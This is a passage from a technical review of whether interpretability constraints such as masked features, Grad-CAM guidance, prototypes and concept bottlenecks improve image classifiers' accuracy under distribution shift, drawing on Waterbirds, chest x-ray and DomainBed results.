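where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The pathway starts from the deepest stage, enlarges each masked result to match the stage before it, and adds the two. A classifier then works from the sum. Yes-or-no choices have no useful gradient, so the method trains the masks with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces each choice with a smooth approximation when computing updates. Every stage also has its own classification loss. On the harder datasets, an extra loss gradually shrinks the share of open cells from 100% to a target such as 25% or 35%.

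Alshami and colleagues tested AIM on TravelingBirds and on Waterbirds-100%, a harder version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its matching background. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny, with EPG computed from Grad-CAM maps. The Waterbirds accuracy is for the worst group.

| Network | Waterbirds-100%: accuracy | EPG | TravelingBirds: accuracy | EPG | ImageNet100: accuracy | EPG |
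|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6% | 57.2 | 59.5% | 74.4 | 89.2% | 91.4 |
| AIM, three stages, 25% open | 73.6% | 60.1 | 77.1% | 79.0 | 90.5% | 91.5 |
| AIM, three stages, 35% open | 77.1% | 57.2 | 71.5% | 72.6 | 90.5% | 89.1 |
| AIM, two stages, 25% open | 74.0% | 58.0 | 77.4% | 85.0 | 90.1% | 92.8 |
| AIM, two stages, 35% open | 78.1% | 68.5 | 71.0% | 77.7 | 90.7% | 91.8 |

The variants gain 34 to 38.5 points on Waterbirds-100% and 11.5 to 17.9 on TravelingBirds, and none loses accuracy on ImageNet100. These gains are far larger than those of Zunino and colleagues, but backgrounds pasted in to mislead the network also leave more room for improvement than a change from photographs to sketches.

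The result is puzzling because in the Waterbirds-100% training set a patch of water predicts "waterbird" as reliably as the bird does, so the labels give a network no reason to prefer the bird. Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network restricted to a few regions will use the ones that generalise best, but nothing in the training set distinguishes those regions. The preference must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the backbone's earlier training on ImageNet.

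The results for the other backbones fit this suspicion. On Waterbirds-100%, one variant of AIM raised a ResNet-50 from 41.3% to 52.2%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and another lowered it to 40.1%. A ResNet-101 gained about 2 points. But on TravelingBirds, the ResNet-50 rose from 50.2% to 65.2% and the ResNet-101 from 19.5% to 45.1%, although the ResNet-101's baseline is strangely low.

### When accuracy rises and localisation falls

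Accuracy and localisation often do not rise together, as they should if AIM works by moving the evidence onto the bird. On TravelingBirds, the variant with three stages and 35% of cells open gained 12 points of accuracy, but its EPG fell from 74.4 to 72.6. On Waterbirds-100%, the same variant gained 37.5 points with no change in EPG.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on the usual 95% version of Waterbirds. Alshami and colleagues varied the target share of open cells:

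| Target share of open cells, three stages | Worst-group accuracy | EPG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 79.6% | 63.5 |
| 10% | 92.2% | 84.3 |
| 20% | 91.5% | 73.0 |
| 30% | 91.4% | 59.0 |
| 40% | 90.7% | 41.7 |

Smaller masks improve both columns, but EPG doubles between the last row and the 10% row while accuracy changes by only 1.5 points. With 40% of cells open, the map is much worse than the ordinary network's, yet accuracy is still 11 points better. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to have little to do with where the map points.

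The added layers could explain the rest of the gain. AIM gives ConvNeXt-tiny up to 10% more parameters, combines features from several depths and adds a loss at each stage. Alshami and colleagues do not report a control that keeps all of this and leaves out the masks, but one of their earlier designs comes close. It put the masks inside the backbone, where they stayed fully open, so the network hid nothing. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% in one setting and 87.4% in another, compared with 81.6% for the ordinary network in the main experiments. The runs varied by about 4 points, so this is only a hint that something other than masking contributes to the gain.

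### The red-herring objection

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already raised this problem with medical images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their experiments led them to doubt the common assumption that a network which generalises badly will have a saliency map that highlights the wrong part of the image, and that correcting the map will improve generalisation.

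They compared ordinary training with five ways of using expert masks:

- "Masked" shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training.
- ActDiff penalises any difference between the network's features for the shuffled image and for the original.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell those two sets of features apart, and trains the first to prevent it.
- GradMask and the loss of Ross and colleagues both penalise input gradients outside the mask.

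In an artificial test, the network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. A small box in a corner indicated the correct answer during training and the wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary training failed completely. The methods that moved the map onto the crosses also improved accuracy, which is consistent with the common assumption.

Two tests on chest x-rays gave different results. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one hospital collection. The second was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in training were x-rayed from one direction. The test sets reversed both correlations. Performance is the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Localisation is the overlap between the input-gradient map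 and the expert mask, from 0 to 1.

| Training | Heart: AUC after shift | Overlap | AUC with no correlation | Pneumonia: AUC after shift | Overlap | AUC with no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
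| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, though its map overlapped slightly less with the expert's boxes. GradMask's map overlapped most with the boxes, but its predictions were no better than guessing. For the heart, the training method that generalised best left the map almost unchanged. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable relationship between overlap and generalisation on real images, and concluded that poor generalisation may not always be caused by a particular part of the image.

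In X-rays, misleading cues can lie inside the region the network is trained to look at. A scanner's contrast and brightness affect every pixel, including those over the heart, so a network can recognise the hospital without looking outside the mask. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and if a detector has learned to recognise the tube, its map may still highlight the right region. On Waterbirds, by contrast, an outline separates the bird exactly from the misleading background.

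The constraints also lowered the AUC when there was no correlation to break. ActDiff reduced it from 0.93 to 0.63 for the heart and from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia. GradMask barely reduced it, but also helped less with pneumonia after the shift.

Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and their shifts severe, and that other settings might show a stronger relationship between the maps and the AUC. Their validation sets had the same reversed correlations as the test sets, so they could tune each method for the shift, which is rarely possible in practice. This tuning helps all the methods and does not explain why the maps and the AUC were only weakly related. It remains unclear whether input gradients and similar maps correctly measured the evidence the network used.

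### Whether the map shows what the network used

Grad-CAM can highlight places that don't influence the prediction. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace this to the averaging step. Suppose the final layer gives a filter a weight of 1 in the two upper cells of the grid and 0 in the two lower ones. The average is 0.5. If the filter responds with a value of 4 in the lower left cell, Grad-CAM gives that cell $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, although that response doesn't affect the prediction. Their HiResCAM method multiplies each response by its own gradient before summing, which gives $0 \times 4 = 0$.

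In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed the same failure in a trained network. They permanently cut the connections from the lower part of the last feature maps in a version of VGG-16, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the prediction. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM still highlighted objects in that excluded region.

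This fault does not affect the experiments of Zunino and colleagues. A ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all cells before a single linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it loses nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in this case. In the gull example above, the cells before the ReLU add up to 1, which equals the score for "gull" apart from a constant.

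But even an exact map of the last layer is a poor guide to the image itself. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, point out that each deep feature depends on a very large part of the picture. A cell over the gull can hold information about the bamboo around it, so a mask that keeps only this cell also keeps that information. Zunino's and AIM's masks both act on such features. BagNets avoid the problem because each of their features depends only on a small patch.

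Aniraj and colleagues used true bird outlines to compare two ways of masking the background on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% when they hid the background in the input image and 84.0% when they applied the same outlines to the deep features.

Researchers also disagree about how to test a map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes randomising a network's weights or training labels to see whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network has learned. It reports that Grad-CAM and plain gradients pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. To confirm that AIM's better localisation does not depend on Grad-CAM, Alshami and colleagues use the two methods that fail, which makes the confirmation weak. Another test hides parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes as the map implies. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based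 Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that Guided Backpropagation does substantially better than plain gradients on this test, so the two tests rank these methods in opposite orders.

### Newer ways to guide the network

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, distinguish alignment, which is how well the map matches the object, from faithfulness, which is how much the highlighted region influences the decision. Earlier work often treated the two as one property. They also criticise the pointing game, because a map can have its brightest pixel on the object even when most of its evidence is elsewhere.

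The method adds $\lambda(\beta - \alpha)$ to the usual loss, where $\alpha$ is the average map value inside the object's outline and $\beta$ is the average outside it. If a map averages 0.6 on a tumour and 0.1 around it, the added term is $-0.5\lambda$, and training pushes it lower. Earlier penalties mostly reduced $\beta$ alone, which a network can achieve with a map whose values are low everywhere.

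Hundal and colleagues tested six networks on photographs of pets and flowers and on breast ultrasound scans. On the scans, a ResNet-18's maps overlapped the outlines by 33.8% when the target regions came from human-checked outlines, and by 2.2% when they came from a CLIP model. They also report that faithfulness improved by over 35% compared with recent work, and that accuracy was better or about the same. The accuracy figures come from held-out images of the same datasets, so they suggest that guidance does little harm to accuracy on familiar images, but they don't show how accurate the networks would be at a new hospital. Some of the improvement in alignment is unsurprising, because the loss rewards the network for the same kind of map that the test scores.

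Aniraj and colleagues instead build the restriction into the architecture. Their model, iFAM, has two stages. The first processes the whole image and selects the patches that seem to belong to the object. The second, a vision transformer, receives only those patches, because a mask switches off every connection to the others. Unlike a saliency map, this mask guarantees that nothing in the excluded patches can reach the second stage directly.

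ImageNet-9 is a test with nine broad classes of images whose backgrounds can be swapped. On the original images, iFAM reached 97.5% accuracy, and an ordinary network with the same type of backbone reached 98.1%. With random backgrounds, iFAM fell to 91.1% and the ordinary network to 87.1%. The restriction came with a loss of 0.6 points on the original images and a gain of 4 points with random backgrounds.

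On Waterbirds, the restriction affected accuracy less than the backbone did. Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on unlabelled images, and got a worst-group accuracy of 95.8% without any masking, compared with 97.0% for their full method. The fine-tuned DINOv2 beat all the earlier methods designed for such shifts, while the same type of transformer pre-trained on ImageNet did not. Researchers who compare a masked network only with an older baseline could easily mistake an improvement from pre-training for an effect of the mask.

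Even iFAM's guarantee is incomplete, because the first stage processes the background and selects what the second stage receives. Aniraj and colleagues note that a selector trained only to help classification can encode the class in which patches it selects. For example, it might keep the left half of every bird on water and the right half of every bird on land. They add losses that push the selected patches to form consistent parts, such as a head or a wing, which makes such a code harder to learn. AIM trains its masks mainly on the classification loss, without this protection, so its masks may also encode the class.

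### What a well-placed map explains

A map that covers the bamboo can reveal a real error, but a map that covers the bird is much weaker evidence that the network is using the right information. The network may still be relying on the wrong property of the bird, or on background information that has spread into the features at the bird's location.

The human studies do not close this gap. Alshami and colleagues showed 107 people pairs of maps, and they preferred AIM's in 70.7% of comparisons. But they were asked which map focused more clearly on the main object, so the study again measured localisation, using people's judgments instead of outlines. Zunino and colleagues asked which explanation was better without defining "better", so people may have judged localisation there too. Neither study asked people to predict what the network would do on a new image, the test that Wong and colleagues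 used for sparse final layers.

Accuracy fell little or not at all in these experiments, but the gain in explainability was modest. The masked network's 62.04% on MSCOCO is therefore very weak evidence of how much accuracy we would lose by using a model whose reasoning a person could follow. The same limit applies to later methods that also use Grad-CAM maps in training, such as Schmidt's DivCAM.

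## Explainability methods on multi-domain benchmarks

Zunino and colleagues trained their masked network on photographs alone. Domain generalisation more often starts from several training domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, so that a network can learn what they share before classifying sketches. In a master's thesis, Schmidt used Grad-CAM maps and prototypes in this setting, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy on some datasets along with more insight into the network. The accuracy claim depends on the baselines, most of which come from a benchmark called DomainBed.

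### The DomainBed protocol

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed because researchers were testing their methods on different datasets, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. DomainBed treats every method alike:

1. Hold out one domain, such as sketches, and train on all the others.
2. Set aside 20% of each domain for choosing settings.
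3. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, and train a network with each.
4. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the held-out domain.
5. Do the same with every other domain held out, and average the results.
6. Repeat everything three times with new random choices.

Step 4 can follow one of three rules. The first picks the network with the highest accuracy on the images set aside from the training domains. The second holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on average. The third uses images from the test domain, but allows only one evaluation per combination of settings and no early stopping. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the third rule a valid benchmark, because a real user would have no labelled images from the new domain. It still gives an idea of how much accuracy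 a better choice of settings could gain.

Colored MNIST, one of DomainBed's seven datasets, shows why the rule matters. Its digits are red or green and belong to two classes. A digit's shape indicates the correct class 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour does so 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. With the third domain held out for testing, a network that classifies by colour gets about 85% accuracy on the training domains and 10% on the test domain, while one that classifies by shape gets 75% on both. The first rule would choose the colour network.

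Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain. On this dataset, it averaged 51.8% accuracy under the first rule and 70.2% with access to the test domain, while ordinary training (ERM) rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation therefore produced better networks than ERM, but there was no way to identify them from the training domains alone.

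Another dataset consists of rotated MNIST digits, and the remaining five contain more realistic images. PACS and DomainNet vary the image style. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of wild animals at four locations.

### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

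Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight methods designed for domain generalisation or similar problems. Under the first rule, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best method, CORAL, which makes the means and covariances of the features similar across domains, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules.

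Their ERM also beat earlier published results, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect that the main reasons are a larger network (ResNet-50, where much earlier work used ResNet-18), careful tuning and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They describe augmentation as a way to remove features. For example, if an image's colours change randomly during training, the network cannot rely much on colour. Ordinary training with good augmentation therefore already provides some of the invariance that special methods are designed to add.

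The special methods also make different assumptions about what stays the same across domains, and nobody can test these assumptions before seeing the new domain. An assumption that holds between photographs and cartoons may be wrong for a new camera in a darker forest.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that their result does not refute the earlier work, since the competing methods might also improve with the same techniques. Their result still makes ERM under the same protocol the baseline that explainability methods need to outperform.

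### Hiding the strongest evidence

Schmidt's main method, DivCAM, builds on Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), which Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. During training, RSC hides the features with the highest gradients, so the network must predict the label from the others. A network that recognises elephants by the trunk would also have to learn the ears and legs, which could help when the trunk is unclear in a sketch.

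RSC alternates at random between hiding whole feature maps and hiding locations. Schmidt found that in a ResNet, the gradients for the last feature maps are the same at every location, so they cannot be used to choose which locations to hide. The published code works around this by taking the gradients from an earlier layer, a step the paper omits.

DivCAM chooses the locations with a Grad-CAM map instead. For each batch of training images, it goes through these steps:

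1. Compute the features $z$ in the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map $M$ for the correct class from these features.
3. Build a mask $m$ that is 0 in the cells with the highest values of $M$ and 1 elsewhere.
4. Keep the mask only for the images that the network already classifies most confidently, and leave the others unmasked.
5. Classify the masked features, compute the cross-entropy loss and update the whole network.

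If $q$ is the threshold for the highest values, the mask and the masked features are

$$m_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M_{ij} \ge q \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \tilde{z}_{ij} = m_{ij}\, z_{ij}$$

A ResNet-50's map has 7 by 7 cells, so hiding the highest-scoring third removes about 16 of the 49. Step 4 is needed because a network whose best evidence is always hidden cannot learn to recognise anything. The DivCAM-S version also steadily raises the share of masked images during training.

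Zunino's mask keeps the evidence on the object, whereas DivCAM hides the strongest evidence wherever it is. DivCAM therefore needs no object outlines, but it can hide useful evidence as well as misleading evidence. If a network recognises a gull mainly by its beak, hiding the beak could lead it to rely on the shape of the wing or on the water behind the bird. Training on several domains with different backgrounds makes reliance on the water less likely but does not rule it out.

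The map probably does not matter much either. Schmidt compared twelve ways of choosing which images to mask, with a ResNet-18 on PACS. Average accuracy ranged from 80.3% to 82.1%. DivCAM-S scored highest, and masking randomly chosen images that the model had classified correctly gave 81.4%. None of the variants hid random regions, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of Grad-CAM from the effect of hiding part of the features.

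DivCAM adds very little explainability. The finished model is an ordinary ResNet, and anyone can compute the same kind of map for a network trained with ERM. Schmidt also shows how the maps change during training. In one example, the map for a giraffe starts on the neck and ends up on the torso. The thesis focuses on accuracy and does not test whether these maps help anyone understand the network.

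### Prototypes from several domains

Schmidt's other two methods make part of the prediction interpretable. ProDrop builds on ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by how closely its parts resemble stored prototypes. ProDrop trains one set of prototypes on all the training domains.

Early results were poor, so Schmidt measured the distances between the prototypes. In some runs, one or two prototypes of a class lay far from the others, which were clustered together. The network seemed to use only a few of its prototypes and to leave the rest nearly untrained. ProtoPNet's losses allow this because they require every image to match at least one of its class's prototypes but do not require the prototypes to differ.

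ProDrop addresses the crowding by applying DivCAM's idea to the prototypes:

1. Compute the image's features and its similarity to every prototype.
2. Among the prototypes of the correct class, find those with the highest similarities.
3. Set these similarities to zero, but only for the images that the network classifies most confidently.
4. Compute the class scores from the remaining similarities.
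5. Update the network with the cross-entropy loss and ProtoPNet's two prototype losses.

Dropping prototypes in this way was tested on PACS at nine values of one parameter, which controls how strongly a resemblance to one class counts against the others. It raised average accuracy at five values, by up to 2.6 points, and lowered it by at most 0.5 points at the other four. But the distances between prototypes improved only marginally, so the gain in accuracy may have little to do with the crowding. Small changes in the parameter also had large effects that followed no pattern. Without dropping, a change from −0.1 to −0.2 lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 78.7%.

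An extra loss that pushes the prototypes of a class apart brought no consistent benefit on top of dropping. Schmidt compared 14 strengths of this loss on the test domains, and the best one gave ProDrop its highest PACS accuracy with a ResNet-18, 82.1%. There is no ERM result under the same conditions, and ProDrop was not competitive with a ResNet-50.

Schmidt also tried giving each training domain its own prototypes, so that the model could classify a sketch using separate photo, art and cartoon prototypes. One version weighted the domains equally, another learned the weights, and a third assigned the prototypes within a single layer to different domains. All three consistently did worse than a single set of prototypes shared by all domains, though the thesis gives no figures.

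D-Transformers store no fixed prototypes. They adapt CrossTransformers, a method by Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman for learning from few examples, and assemble new prototypes for each image from a set of example images. Linear layers turn the features at each location into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Let $q_p$ be the query at location $p$ of the new image, and let $k_{im}$ and $v_{im}$ be the key and value at location $m$ of example image $i$. For one class and one training domain, the prototype $t_p$ is

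$$a_{im} = \frac{\exp\big(k_{im}\cdot q_p/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_{i',m'}\exp\big(k_{i'm'}\cdot q_p/\sqrt{d}\big)} \qquad t_p = \sum_{i,m} a_{im}\, v_{im}$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The weights $a_{im}$, called attention, are larger where the example resembles the new image. If the location shows a dog's ear and the scaled similarities to three places in the examples are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The prototype then consists mostly of the first place, which may be another dog's ear. The class score is the inner product of each prototype with the new image's own value at that location, averaged over locations and added up over the training domains.

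In principle, a person could look up which parts of which example images most influenced a prediction, but Schmidt leaves such visualisations of prototypes to future work. The backbone that determines similarity is as opaque as ProtoPNet's.

### Accuracy beside ordinary training

The table shows Schmidt's results with a ResNet-50 in DomainBed. The ERM and CORAL figures come from a later, larger set of DomainBed results than the one in the 2020 paper. The results in every column except the last use model selection on the training domains.

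| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average | Average with limited test-domain access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% | 65.0% |
| CORAL | 78.8% | 86.2% | 68.7% | 47.6% | 41.5% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| RSC | 77.1% | 85.2% | 65.5% | 46.6% | 38.9% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| DivCAM-S | 77.8% | 85.4% | 65.2% | 48.0% | 40.7% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
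| D-Transformers | 78.7% | 84.2% | – | 42.9% | – | – | – |

DivCAM-S has an average accuracy 0.1 points above ERM's with model selection on the training domains and 0.4 points below it with access to the test domain. Its lead comes almost entirely from Terra Incognita, where the margins of error are 1.8 points for ERM and 1.2 for DivCAM-S. With access to the test domain, ERM is ahead on that dataset, with 53.0% against 51.3%. CORAL, which is not an explainability method, is ahead of DivCAM-S on both averages.

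These figures are evidence that DivCAM-S is about as accurate as ordinary training, but not that it is generally more accurate. DivCAM-S is slightly more accurate than RSC on both averages, so choosing the hidden regions with Grad-CAM instead of RSC's gradients may help.

The claim of state-of-the-art accuracy comes from an experiment outside DomainBed, on PACS with a ResNet-18, where DivCAM-S averaged 84.10%. Huang and colleagues had reported 85.15% for RSC, but Schmidt got an average of 83.12% from five runs of their code. DivCAM-S therefore leads only when compared with the reproduced figure. Using that figure is reasonable because it averages several runs, but a one-point lead over one method on one dataset is modest.

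Ordinary training scored 79.05% in the same comparison, a figure Schmidt took from earlier work. Against that baseline, DivCAM-S seems to gain 5 points on PACS. In DomainBed, with a larger network and equal tuning for both, it scores 0.1 points below ordinary training. Schmidt recognises the problem and observes that tuning a learning-rate schedule improved any of these methods more than switching to a better method did. The thesis has no table for this, but the observation fits what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found.

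D-Transformers are more informative about how interpretability affects accuracy, because part of their prediction is readable. They were 1.2 points more accurate than ERM on VLCS, 1.3 points less accurate on PACS and 3.2 points less accurate on Terra Incognita. Schmidt attributes the Terra Incognita result to the camera-trap pictures, in which animals are often far away or only partly visible, so a 7 by 7 grid may be too coarse to extract useful prototypes.

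This can only be part of the explanation. Most of the loss comes from a single camera, where D-Transformers got 29.4% and ERM got 42.1%. With access to the test domain, D-Transformers got 51.1% on that camera, ahead of ERM's 49.3%, and the gap on the whole dataset shrank to 0.6 points. On VLCS and PACS, the two methods were then within 0.2 points of each other. So the prototypes seem able to match ordinary training on all three datasets, but their accuracy on Terra Incognita depends heavily on settings that are hard to choose without seeing the new domain.

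Schmidt also tried to improve DivCAM-S with two of other researchers' techniques for making such maps cover objects more accurately. On PACS with a ResNet-50, one lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 84.0% and the other to 83.8%. Two methods for making features or maps similar across domains did not help either. As in the experiments with AIM and with chest x-rays, there was no sign that better maps make a network more accurate.

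### The benchmarks with large pre-trained backbones

Since then, larger backbones and new training methods have raised accuracy on these benchmarks far beyond the differences in Schmidt's table. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, followed the DomainBed protocol with three backbones and reported these averages over the same five datasets:

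| Backbone | Linear probe | Best earlier method in the comparison | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 64.0% | 68.3% | 75.4% |
| ViT-B/16 transformer, pre-trained on ImageNet | 67.3% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 transformer from CLIP | 75.7% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

With a linear probe, replacing the ResNet-50 with CLIP's transformer adds almost 12 points, while the best and worst of the 15 methods with complete results in Schmidt's table are less than 6 points apart.

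The new method uses CLIP's text network to turn the phrase "a photo of a" and the class name into a fixed list of numbers, called an anchor. It then trains the image network so that each image's features point towards the anchor of the correct class. Another loss is lower when the average of a class's features over the batch is a longer vector. Two features of length 1 have an average of length 1 if they point the same way, but only 0.71 if they are at right angles. The loss therefore pushes sketches and photographs of an elephant towards the same features, which leaves less room for information about style. With the ResNet-50 on DomainNet, adding this loss to the basic anchor loss raised accuracy from 35.5% to 57.6%.

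This restricts the information that reaches the label, as a concept bottleneck does, but doesn't make that information interpretable. The anchors identify only the classes, not the reasons an image belongs to one. Even random anchors reached 76.6% on Office-Home, against 79.0% for anchors derived from text, though they fell far behind on DomainNet, which has 345 classes. So discarding information can help a great deal when image style changes, even if nobody can interpret what is left.

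High scores with large backbones are weaker evidence of generalisation than they used to be. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, which probably include many sketches and cartoons, so these styles are unlikely to be new to it. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains within the standard benchmarks are not well separated, and concludes that the benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because the pre-training data contained similar images. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, describes PACS and VLCS as nearly saturated, while Office-Home and DomainNet still show differences between methods.

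In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) divided DomainBed's test images by how well the backbone had learned them in pre-training. Recent methods did very well on the images it had learned well, but every method tested did poorly on the others. According to their results, the backbone must have learned similar images well; their presence in the pre-training data is not enough.

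The figures from Lyou and colleagues fit this account. Without any training on the task, CLIP scores 96.1% on PACS but only 34.4% on Terra Incognita, whose dark and blurred pictures are probably less like the captioned images it was trained on. Even their new method reaches only 75.1% there. To reduce the influence of leaked data, they also tested DINOv2, a backbone pre-trained without labels, and their method still clearly outperformed a linear probe. They nevertheless caution that leakage makes it hard to tell how much of the progress is real.

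None of the methods in their comparison is presented as interpretable, so the comparison does not show how an interpretable method would rank. *TIDE* (2024) proposes locally interpretable models for domain generalisation that allow corrections at test time. Zeng and colleagues tested their concept bottlenecks, with the penalty on style-dependent concepts, on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet. But they trained on one domain at a time and tested on the rest, with a larger CLIP backbone, so their results are not comparable with the DomainBed averages.

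Many concept bottlenecks are no more flexible than a linear probe on frozen CLIP features, so the results for linear probes suggest how large the gap might be. With CLIP's ViT-B/16, an ordinary probe is 10.6 points less accurate than the new method, which retrains the backbone. Zeng's penalty made some bottlenecks more accurate than an ordinary probe under a change of style, but by less than 10.6 points. An interpretable method would probably have to retrain the backbone too to compete on these benchmarks.

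## When a constraint helps under shift and when it hurts

A concept bottleneck gained 14.5 points over a standard network on TravelingBirds, while DivCAM-S gained almost nothing over ordinary training in DomainBed. The usual argument that interpretability helps a model generalise can account for both results, because it rests on four premises that hold in some settings and not in others:

1. The black-box model relies on spurious features.
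2. The constraint keeps those features out of the prediction.
3. The constraint lets through enough invariant features to predict the label well.
4. Training can find those invariant features in the available data.

If all four are true, the constrained model should be more accurate than the black box after the shift. It may still be less accurate before the shift, because a spurious feature is useful as long as its relation to the label lasts.

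### How the premises can fail

Black-box models often rely on spurious features. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this as quite common across benchmarks and gives textures, backgrounds and clinical shortcuts as examples. But whether models do this depends on the training data. Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, found that every method they tested generalised decently when the training data contained no spurious features. On coloured digits with such features, ordinary training got 57% and their method got 78%.

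Whether a feature is spurious also depends on where people will use the model. According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it fails to generalise. If a camera is used only on the coast, water in the background is a good clue that a bird is a gull, and a constraint that removes this clue only loses information.

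A constraint can also leave the spurious feature in place. When Bénard and colleagues retrained their bottleneck on bird concepts alone, it was still 41 points less accurate for waterbirds on land than for those on water. A constraint can instead remove too much. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept a quarter of the bird concepts, a plain bottleneck fell 15 points behind an ordinary network on clean images. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that expert-made concepts do not transfer easily between tasks or even datasets, so borrowing a concept list from elsewhere may not help.

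Finally, training may not find the right features even when the constraint permits them. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* that when many predictors do well on familiar data, it is hard to tell which ones use invariant features without additional supervision. AIM had this problem on Waterbirds-100%, where the background predicted the training labels as well as the bird did.

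### An example with yes-or-no cues

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and a classifier has two cues for telling them apart. One is a named body part, webbed feet, which indicates the correct class 90% of the time both in training and after the shift. The other is the background, which indicates the correct class 95% of the time in training and 50% after the shift. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent.

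The classifier has to choose between the cues only when they disagree. In training, the background is right and the feet are wrong in $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of images, and the reverse is true in $0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5\%$, so the most accurate rule there is to always follow the background. This rule scores 95% on familiar images and 50% after the shift. A model restricted to webbed feet scores 90% on both, so the restriction lowers accuracy by 5 points before the shift and raises it by 40 points after.

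In this example, the restriction improves accuracy whenever the background's accuracy falls below 90%. If the background had been accurate in only 85% of training images, the unrestricted rule would have used the feet anyway, and the restriction would have made no difference.

Adding "water" to the permitted concepts gives the restricted model both cues again. Its best rule in training is then to follow the background, and its accuracy returns to 95% before the shift and 50% after it. A person can now see that the model relies on water, but unless someone acts on this, the model generalises no better than the black box.

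The restriction can also do harm. Suppose webbed feet are right only 80% of the time, and a third cue that is not on the concept list, such as the bird's overall proportions, is right 97% of the time before and after the shift. If the cues are independent, the best rule weights each one by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often it is right in training. The weights are 1.39 for the feet, 3.48 for the proportions and 2.94 for the background. Any two of these outweigh the third, so the best training rule is a majority vote. At least two cues are right 98.3% of the time in training and 88.5% after the shift, so these are the vote's accuracies. The model restricted to webbed feet gets 80% on both.

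| Cues available | Cues the model may use | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet (90%), background | Both | 95% | 50% |
| Same | Feet | 90% | 90% |
| Same | Feet and "water" | 95% | 50% |
| Feet (80%), proportions (97%), background | All three | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Same | Feet | 80% | 80% |
| Same | Feet and proportions | 97% | 97% |

The last row shows what a constraint on image regions could achieve if it removed the background completely. The model could still use the bird's proportions without having a name for them, so it would lose 1.3 points before the shift and gain 8.5 after it.

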